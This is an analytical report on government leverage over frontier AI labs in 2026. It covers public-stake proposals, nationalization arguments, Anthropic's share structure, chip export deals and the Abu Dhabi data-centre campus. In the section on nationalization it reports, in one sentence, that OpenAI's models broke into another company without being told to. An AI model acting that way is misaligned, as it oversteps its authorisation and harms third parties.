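There is no public evidence that officials have used a delay to win an unrelated concession. OpenAI gave them information about its partners and more time for testing, both of which were clearly related to security. Labs also have some influence over the terms, since the review window shrank by two-thirds before Trump signed the order. Investors do not seem to have stayed worried for long. In June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government control over releases was "hugely bearish"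 for the labs, but by October investors were discussing a valuation for OpenAI about two-thirds higher than in March.

Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay than the framework allows the government. On 30 November, it announced that it would hold back its next model for six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic can probably accept that delay while Fable 5.2 is still among the best models on sale. The company also urged the federal government to pause AI training, which would slow its American rivals too, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek.

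## Public ownership: from wartime seizures to the 2026 stake proposals

Pre-release reviews give officials some influence over when a lab sells a model, but no share of the lab's income and no say in what it builds next. Owning a lab could in principle give a government both. When American governments have taken over or bought into companies, they have usually gained only one of these, money or control, and sometimes neither.

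### Seizures and stakes before AI

| Case | Dates | Control for the government | Money for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | December 1917 to March 1920 | Full | A loss of more than $1 billion |
| Telephone system | August 1918 to July 1919 | Mostly on paper | No profit |
| Steel mills | April to June 1952 | On paper | None |
| US Steel "golden share" | From June 2025 | A veto over certain decisions | None |
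| Intel stake | From August 2025 | Very little | Just under 10% of the shares |

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads when wartime traffic jammed the lines. His administration ran them as one system, and Congress guaranteed the owners an annual rent based on their earnings over the previous three years. The government bore the risk of rising costs and lost heavily as a result. Rail unions wanted the lines to stay public after the war, but Congress returned them to their owners.

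The telephone takeover changed less. AT&T's managers kept running its network under the Post Office, which approved higher long-distance rates. The company may well have gained more from the year of federal control than the government did.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Less than eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. No law allowed it, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power five years earlier. A president who wants to take over an AI lab would therefore need an act of Congress or the lab's consent. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay owners for property it takes.

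The Trump administration has acquired stakes in companies by agreement. In 2025, Intel gave the government shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel had already been awarded but not paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

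The US Steel deal, by contrast, gave the government a veto over some company decisions but no claim on profits. The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed Washington's approval to buy US Steel, and Trump gave it in exchange for a single share that carries the veto. US Steel can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift jobs abroad or close certain plants early without the president's agreement. In September 2025, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Illinois plant after Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly threatened to use the share.

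Both companies needed something from the government, which set its terms before providing it. Roosevelt failed to set terms first with Aramco's owners in 1943.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. The fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had by then been discussing a stake with Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares.

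Trump confirmed the discussions on 5 June. He described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", making the public "a partner with the companies". Two days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, had proposed that the government take half of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics.

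*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for either plan. A donation would avoid the problem that defeated Truman's steel seizure, because the owners would have agreed to it. But Intel received grants in exchange for its shares, and the government was not paying the labs anything similar.

Sanders published his bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It would impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's stock, payable in shares. According to Bloomberg, as cited by Yang (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the tax would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, and the government would receive voting shares, equal representation on each board and the power to block decisions that harm the public. An independent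 commission would manage the fund, which McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts at about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American about $1,000 a year.

In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was floating a more modest idea, that each leading American lab give 5% of its equity to a public fund (summarised in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A rule for every lab would suit OpenAI better than giving up equity alone, since its rivals would give up the same share.

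Anthropic stayed out of the June talks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). As of 6 July, it had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The export order that shut down Fable 5 had ended six days earlier, after 18 days. The administration's leverage over Anthropic was probably greatest during the shutdown, when it won testing access and better safeguards but apparently never asked for shares. Trump was still promoting stakes in AI companies on 22 June, during the shutdown, so different officials were probably pursuing security and wealth-sharing separately.

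### What 5% would buy

At the labs' spring 2026 valuations, a stake would have been worth the following:

| | Valuation | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $48.3 billion | $482.5 billion |
| Both | $1,817 billion | about $91 billion | about $909 billion |

Trump said a stake would make the American people rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Divided among 340 million people, $91 billion is a one-time payment of about $270 each. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, as under Sanders's plan, each person would get about $13 a year. Even a 50% stake in both labs would supply only 13% of Sanders's $7 trillion fund, so most of it would have to come from other companies, presumably much larger ones like Google and Microsoft.

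The stake's value could still grow quickly. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). After one day of trading, the price was just over $97, which made 5% of Anthropic worth about $88 billion, nearly as much as 5% of both companies combined had been worth in the spring. That value could fall just as quickly, because these valuations rest mostly on profits the labs would earn after the mid-2030s.

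A 5% stake would give the government almost no control over Anthropic. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, sets out five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
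| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Even if the government bought every Class A share, it would lose any ordinary vote on which the founders agreed and have no say over the directors the trust chooses. The trust, whose trustees can't profit from the company, exists to protect Anthropic's stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It initially chose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and gained more seats as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

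The arrangement has some gaps. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days. In either case, a government with a large block of Class A shares would have more influence. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust isn't an absolute barrier either. But none of these gaps would help a government that wanted something from Anthropic within a month.

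Half of the ordinary shares would not be enough to avoid the problem, so Sanders's bill avoids it by requiring equal representation on the board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a body with a public mission controls a for-profit company.

The founders' share, like the government's share in US Steel, gives its holder a great deal of power but no money. A government that mainly wanted control would do better to ask for a share like that than for $91 billion of ordinary stock.

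### Where the proposals stood in December

By early December 2026, the US government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic went public without a share class for the government.

Anthropic instead created a fund of its own. On 18 October, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) described a plan for the company to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic owns the fund outright. The fund's 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, are Class N and have no ordinary votes.

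That is the same percentage Altman had suggested giving to the government, but Anthropic's board decides how to spend the money. A new administration could not redirect it, and voters who objected to the spending could only pressure the company. Anthropic presented the fund as part of its mission. The fund may also weaken the political case for a compulsory stake, which would suit a company about to sell shares.

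Musk also promised to give every child in America one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, next year (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). OpenAI was still exploring ways to share its profits (Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026)).

Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), so Sanders could reintroduce it with better prospects of a hearing. To become law, it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and few Republicans are likely to back a tax of half a company's stock.

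A negotiated stake in OpenAI looks more plausible. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and giving the government a stake would be simpler before then because relatively few investors would have to agree. After the sale, ordinary shareholders could sue over a gift that reduced the value of their shares.

### The case for nationalization

A frontier model may be able to do things that governments have never let private companies do. Officials worry most about hacking, and OpenAI's models have already broken into another company without being told to. A frontier model's weights are also a target for foreign spies, and Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model suggests that it did not think its existing protection was good enough. A state has intelligence agencies, vetted staff and guarded sites, and it already keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands. On this view, if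 several competing companies hold a comparable capability, safety depends on the least careful of them.

A separate argument for public ownership is that it would share the gains from AI. The public helped write the text that trained the models, but a small group owns the companies. Ordinary taxes would capture some of the profit, but much of the wealth so far has come from rising share prices, which American owners pay tax on only when they sell. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, the government will also collect less income tax just as more people need its help. Owning shares would give the public an income that grows with the labs.

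The argument about private power doesn't depend on either of these. Seven founders can together outvote all of Anthropic's other ordinary shareholders, and trustees whom the public didn't elect choose most of the board. If a company like this had the only model that could do a certain kind of military or scientific work, its owners could decide who was allowed to do that work. Sanders argues that Congress can't regulate the industry normally because AI companies can spend unlimited money on advertisements against any member who tries. Owning half of each company and holding half of its board seats would give the public a direct say in its decisions.

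The last step is weak because an industry strong enough to stop Congress from regulating it would surely also stop Congress from taking half its shares. The argument is more convincing as a plan for after a disaster, when the industry's advertisements might no longer work.

### The case against

An AI lab's most valuable asset is its staff, and a state can't seize them. Many researchers own shares and could afford to leave. Some have said publicly that they don't want to build weapons, and Anthropic's founders have said so in part. The atomic programme kept excellent scientists by hiring contractors to run its laboratories, but no private competitors were offering them more money. Its plants also kept producing plutonium while their managers changed, whereas an AI lab that loses even four months to resignations and reorganisation may lose its whole lead over open-weight models.

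The state can also abuse what it owns. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its views, and blocked the punishment. She could rule because Anthropic, a separate company, had sued. A state-owned lab could not sue its owner, and its managers could not refuse to provide domestic surveillance without losing their jobs. The best models would belong to the institution that already runs the police, the army and the tax office. This is a concern for those who most fear private power, because nationalization would transfer that power to the state, where it would face fewer outside checks, instead of breaking it up.

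Nationalization might also slow progress. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic release new models quickly partly because they would otherwise lose customers to each other. A single public owner would face much less of that pressure. Some supporters of nationalization would welcome slower progress for safety reasons, but a takeover would slow only the American labs. Moonshot and DeepSeek would keep going, and as they caught up, Washington would lose its leverage over foreign buyers.

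Owning a company also makes it hard for a government to regulate it strictly. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government strong reasons never to let the companies fail. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that even a 5% stake raises questions about conflicts of interest. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the labs may want such a conflict. A government with a large stake in them would be slower to regulate them and quicker to protect them from Chinese competition or bankruptcy.

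Most of the disagreement is about private power. A government can share the gains through taxes or non-voting shares without running a lab. It can also guard a lab's weights, or order the lab to withhold a model, without owning it, and public ownership did not keep atomic secrets from Soviet spies. A government needs control from inside only if it wants to decide what a lab builds, and that is also where abuse by the state would do the most harm.

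### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization, or growing state control without full ownership, is well under way. Since February 2026, the federal government has excluded one lab from military work, switched off that lab's best model, asked another lab to limit a launch, and established regular testing of new models, all without owning any part of either company.

These powers mostly let officials block what labs do. The June order took Fable 5 offline faster than any shareholder vote could have, but it could not have made Anthropic train a model for the Pentagon. A golden share would also consist mostly of vetoes. The government could use it to stop a lab from moving its headquarters abroad, selling itself to a foreign buyer or publishing its weights. These vetoes would be useful because export law covers such actions only partly, and they would cost the government nothing. The government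 would need a board majority or a law to direct a lab's research.

A large stake without control could leave the government worse off than no stake. In the earlier bargaining example, a government that ignored the lab's shareholders lost only 40 from a shutdown that was worth 50 to it, so its threat was believable. If it owned part of the lab, it would also count its share of the lab's 80 in lost sales:

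- With a 5% stake, it would lose 44, so the threat still works.
- With a 12.5% stake, it would lose exactly the 50 that it gained.
- With a 50% stake and no control, it would lose 80 and would not carry out the threat.

The lab would then have gained protection by giving shares away, which fits Zuckerman's suspicion. A real government might keep the fund so separate that security officials ignored its losses, and Sanders's independent commission could help do this. But if the fund paid every household yearly, an order that cut the payment would be unpopular even if the fund's managers were independent.

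The 5% stake Altman proposed is small enough that most government threats against the labs would remain credible. It would still weaken those threats somewhat, because a 10% fall in both labs' share prices would cost the public fund about $9 billion at the spring valuations.

### Does a larger premium favour a takeover?

The same example can show when a full takeover makes sense. Suppose the government buys the lab at a fair price and keeps selling the model on the same terms. If the shareholders are American, the payment only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, so the country neither gains nor loses from it. The country gains 50 from removing the security risk. But if the lab falls behind under state management, the country loses everything the premium was worth to it, as it would in a shutdown.

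The takeover is worthwhile if the chance of falling behind, multiplied by that loss, is less than 50.

| Frontier premium | Country's loss if the lab falls behind | Lowest chance of keeping the lead that justifies a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0% |
| 33 | 50 | 0% |
| 80 | 120 | 58% |
| 200 | 300 | 83% |

When the premium is small, little is lost if the government runs the lab badly, but it also has little reason to buy the lab, because a shutdown would remove the same risk with less trouble. At a premium of 80, a shutdown would do more harm than good, while a takeover would be worthwhile if the government were reasonably good at running the lab. At 200, the government would have to be very good at it. A larger premium therefore makes a takeover look better compared with a shutdown, but worse compared with leaving the lab alone.

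The state would also have to keep the lab at the frontier year after year. A lab with a 90% chance each year of staying there has only a 59% chance of doing so for five years running. Wilson returned the railroads after 26 months with the tracks still in place, but an AI lab's models would be several generations old after that long.

The price also rises with the premium. Buying Anthropic at its first-day closing price would have cost about $1.75 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. Sanders's tax would avoid that cost, though the companies would certainly argue in court that it amounted to taking their property without payment.

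The calculation assumes that the security benefit stays at 50 however capable the model is. If the danger grew in proportion to the premium, the benefit at a premium of 200 would be 125, and the required chance of success would again be 58%. If the danger grew faster than the premium, a larger premium would favour a takeover. That could happen with hacking, where officials have treated the ability of Anthropic's Mythos as a threshold above which every model needs their attention. The choice depends on how quickly the danger grows compared with the economic value, which nobody has measured.

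Politicians calling for public stakes have so far rarely mentioned any lab's lead. OpenAI and the White House had been discussing the idea since at least mid-2025, well before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026. Sanders announced his plan two days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, and Trump explained on 5 June that "there's so much money and it's so big". Both men were responding to the labs' wealth, and they named several companies, not just the leader. The premium on the most capable models probably contributed to these calls indirectly, since investors would not value the labs so highly without it. But the events of 2026 give little support to the prediction that calls for ownership would grow when one lab pulled ahead. A lab with a long lead might instead provoke demands for control first and money second.

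## Chips and data centres as bargaining tools

A government that owns no shares in a lab can still have leverage over it by controlling its supply of chips. A lab needs many thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and it also needs chips to run the model for customers. If the lab can't get new chips, its next model falls behind and its current one can serve only a limited number of people.

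Chips are also easier to control than model weights, because very few factories can make leading chips and officials can count their output. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who consider computing power unusually easy to govern for these reasons. David Sacks, defending chip sales to the Gulf in May 2025, said that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National (2025).

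TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. Nvidia therefore needs an American licence to send its leading chips to China.

Washington has used its control over chips mostly on foreign buyers. At home, it could issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act to put other buyers ahead of an uncooperative lab, but there is no public sign that it has. An American lab is more exposed through the cloud companies that rent it chips, which is why Hegseth's attempted boycott was so dangerous for Anthropic.

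### Why a large market buys less access

A software company can serve a million more customers at almost no cost, so it wants to be in every large market and will accept some local rules. In *Cut Off*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that frontier AI is different because every answer uses chips that the lab could have used for another customer or for research. When Leicht was writing, shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the company was so short of computing power that it was looking for spare capacity at its rival xAI.

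A government that threatens to close its market to an AI lab has leverage only when the lab has chips to spare. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 customers, who each pay 40. If 150 want to buy, losing one costs the lab nothing, because another takes their place. If only 90 want to buy, losing one costs the lab nearly 40. A software firm, by contrast, loses the sale whenever a customer leaves.

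Leicht doesn't expect falling prices to solve the problem. Abilities like those of Mythos may be very cheap in a year, but its successor won't be, and a company will need the successor to defend itself against hackers who have it.

This argument has limits, as Anthropic's accounts show. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, so it would want to serve almost anyone at full price if it had the chips. It also spent about four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, and could shift some of that capacity to them. The shortage may also end. If demand falls short of expectations, Anthropic's cloud contracts will leave it paying for idle chips, and losing a customer will matter again.

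While tokens remain scarce, how much a country's customers can pay matters more than how many there are. A Swiss bank can outbid other users, but a health ministry in a poor country usually can't, however many patients it has.

### From one rule to separate deals

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, set terms for sending AI chips to each, and restricted exports of some models' weights. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) interprets the rule as a way to build alliances by attaching conditions to exports. American companies and several allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting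 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Step in US chip policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops it and announces agreements with Gulf states |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD may sell weaker chips to China for 15% of the revenue |
| November 2025 | Commerce approves up to 35,000 advanced chips each for an Emirati and a Saudi company |
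| December 2025 | Trump lets Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for 25% |
| July 2026 | The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences |
| November 2026 | Commerce repeals the Diffusion Rule and adds new licence requirements |

Under a published rule, every country knows in advance what it can buy and on what conditions. This helps buyers but leaves officials with little to trade. Separate deals let Washington ask each country for something different and change the terms later.

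The November rule brought back a little of what the Diffusion Rule would have done. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because chips sent there are more likely than usual to reach unauthorised users. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. For example, an exporter could supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to supply a Malaysian competitor. That gives the five governments a reason to invite American operators, who are also subject to US authority.

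The same rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. Data centres already above that threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could penalise them with measures such as import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules.

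Alongside these restrictions, the Trump administration wants other countries to build on American AI. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American companies' chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package. A country that buys the package depends on American suppliers at every layer, so Washington could put pressure on it through any of them.

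Buyers can see this too. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht supports such exports, and he has co-written a report on how the United States might organise them. He warns that if the terms don't feel safe, countries may spend their money on national models, which he expects to fail. The June order on Fable 5 made the package harder to sell. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) still listed the global adoption of American technology among the government's aims.

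### Nvidia's price for selling to China

When Nvidia wanted to resume chip sales to China, the US government asked for a share of the revenue. Jensen Huang described the negotiations to House committees soon after he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), Huang testified that Trump first asked for 50%, and that Huang proposed 15% and then accepted 25% once Trump decided on it.

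Huang also said Nvidia would find it very hard to make a profit if the government took 50% of revenue. If so, 25% of revenue was about half of the profit on each chip, which is the equal split that Nash's rule predicts. One deal is weak evidence for the rule, and Huang had a reason to understate the margin. If the margin was larger, the government got less than half of the profit.

The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Taiwanese-made chips therefore have to enter the United States before they go to China.

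The arrangement had earned little by late 2026. Commerce had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million.

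Washington's power to block Nvidia's sales did not let it make China buy the chips when they were available. Chinese companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips, but Beijing gave them up to avoid relying on a supplier that had cut China off before. This strongly supports the prediction that countries that lose access will pay for alternatives even after access returns.

The sales also conflicted with the American aim of keeping leverage over neutral countries. That leverage depends on Chinese models being worse than American ones, and every H200 that reaches a Chinese lab helps it catch up. A noticeable narrowing of that gap hardly seems worth $600 million a quarter. Supporters of the sales could answer that Chinese firms would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers and help them improve.

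### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest Gulf agreement is with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). When Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced a ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, according to the US Department of Commerce. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

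G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the campus. One gigawatt of its capacity is for Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

The US and UAE governments reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to jointly strengthen checks on customers, the trade site Verdict reported. Lutnick wrote that the US would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only if their operators had Washington's approval. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

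Besides G42's chips, the UAE gets a data-centre business within reach of nearly half the world's population, and it was to become the first country with nationwide access to ChatGPT. But OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* contains no commitment to supply the newest models or to continue supplying any model. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in OpenAI's American data centres, on top of an earlier promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

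Washington released the chips slowly. Six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 for G42 (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*), about a third of the yearly share SemiAnalysis had reported. The Emirati ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the deal. G42 volunteered to test a monitoring system that shows American officials in real time who is using its chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

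In July 2026, the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, stopped needing licences for AI chips. Commerce's main reasons, which had little to do with hosting data centres, included Emirati help during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Britain similarly regained access to American atomic secrets partly because it was a useful military ally. Commerce approves companies individually, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so it could presumably drop one without changing the country's status.

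*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42 had finished the first two buildings by early December 2026, with 200 megawatts of capacity. That is 4% of the planned total, and the rest may be built very differently. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and a month later Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the UAE was redesigning the project as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether the new plan had final approval. Vernon's theory covers bargaining between a company and its host, but a large fixed site also gives leverage to the host's enemies.

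Each side could withhold something once the campus is running:

| Party | What it can withhold | What makes the threat costly |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Electricity, permits and future investment | It would idle buildings that an Emirati company built, and lose future chips |
| US government | New chips, G42's approval and permission to supply models | American companies have most of the capacity |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Models and the staff who run the cluster | They would lose sales and a regional base |

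Chips that have already arrived would keep working. If OpenAI left, G42 could run open-weight models on its own share of the chips. This protects the UAE against losing AI altogether, but the country would still lose the extra value of having the most capable models.

Investment may give the UAE more leverage than electricity. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An investor has little hold over a lab that already has its money, unless the lab expects to raise more the next year. A threat to withhold future investment would worry Anthropic less, because it still holds most of the money it has raised.

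### Trading data centres for guaranteed access

Leicht proposes in *Cut Off* that American allies make this kind of exchange explicit. A host country would offer American cloud companies cheap or reserved electricity in return for contracts guaranteeing it continued access to frontier models. If the companies broke the contract, the host could cut the power, leaving them with an expensive data centre they couldn't run. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies would lobby against it to protect their investments.

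In the bargaining model's earlier example, a cut-off costs a foreign buyer 80 a year and the home state almost nothing, so the home state can demand 40. Suppose the buyer also hosts a data centre, and cutting its power would cost the American owner 30. If Washington counts the owner's loss as its own, it can demand only half the difference between 80 and 30, which is 25.

| Arrangement | Host's loss from a cut-off | Washington's loss | Concession Washington can demand |
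|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| American company pays for the site | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| Host pays for the site, which then stands idle | 110 | 0 | 55 |

The last row shows the danger for a country that finances its own campus to attract American operators. Washington can threaten that investment as well as the supply of models. The real figure would be lower if the host could fill the site with open-weight models or other customers, but American conditions on the chips may restrict which customers it can accept. Leicht's exchange works only if the American company puts in most of the money.

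A host state's leverage over a company with a data centre there weakens each year. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, of which $7 billion pays for chips that last five years and $3 billion for buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If both lose value steadily, the owner has about $8.5 billion at stake after one year and $3.8 billion after four. The site needs new chips every few years, but a company that feared the host would cut off its power wouldn't install them. The owner could also reduce its loss by shipping the old chips home, unless the host seized them.

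Washington might ignore the data centre owner's loss. Leicht expects the technology companies to lobby angrily, but Amazon's chief executive alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 before the June 2026 order. A cloud company that sells many labs' models has less to lose from an order against one of them. Officials who believed a model could help hackers would also be unlikely to change their minds because a data centre abroad had been shut down. A host country that cut the power in response would punish a company for its government's decision and lose the site's taxes and jobs.

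The guarantee works better against the lab itself. Leicht distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI: suppliers may raise prices, reduce supply when computing power runs short, or cut a country off. A supplier that raised prices sharply or broke its promises would have something to lose in the host country.

Deliberate degradation would be harder to prove. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) warns of a "soft kill switch", where a supplier slows its responses, lowers a model's accuracy or substitutes an older version while denying it. A host could guard against this by regularly running the same tests on the local service and the one Americans use, and by specifying in the contract how much the results may differ.

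Hosting a data centre probably helps most with shortages, because it adds computing power. A contract could reserve part of the capacity for local hospitals, companies and ministries, so they wouldn't have to outbid users elsewhere. The lab would also have less reason to cut supply, because it couldn't easily use a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Oslo to serve other customers if the host objected.

The November repeal removed one obstacle to such contracts. It abolished the Diffusion Rule's special category for model weights, which could have required labs to get licences before placing some models in foreign data centres. But Commerce could still stop a lab by letter, as it did with Anthropic, and the lab could still delete its weights from the site. A host that wanted protection from Washington as well as from the lab would need Washington's signature on the contract and a way to deter breaches.

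The need for new chips gives the host country and the company a chance to renegotiate every few years. The host could withhold the next block of electricity until the company had delivered its latest models, instead of threatening to cut off power it already supplies. Promising power in stages would hurt the host much less than a shutdown, and the company would find the threat easier to believe. Washington's slow release of chips to G42 suggests that it already uses the same method.

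## Allies and middle powers: sovereign AI and the search for guaranteed access

The United Arab Emirates could offer Washington investment, electricity and help in a war. Most American allies had no comparable deal when Lutnick's letter cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Since then, they have asked for a promise of continued access and, with less urgency, funded their own AI.

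### Reactions to the cut-off

The European Commission accepted that the models raised real cybersecurity concerns but objected to the treatment of allies. Two days after the order, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

Rennolds's *'Wake-up call'* collected blunter statements from national politicians. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight". The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders said he wanted his Fable 5 back.

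The immediate damage was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for four days, too short a time for any hospital to come to rely on it, and no European bank had ever had access to Mythos. The politicians were reacting mainly to how easily the same thing could happen again with a model that people did rely on.

*Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) appeared on the day Lutnick withdrew the order. A European office would have given European users little protection, because Anthropic's founders and main suppliers would still be American, and sending a new model's weights to Vienna would be an export in the ordinary sense. The Commerce Department could forbid that on firmer legal ground than it had for blocking remote use.

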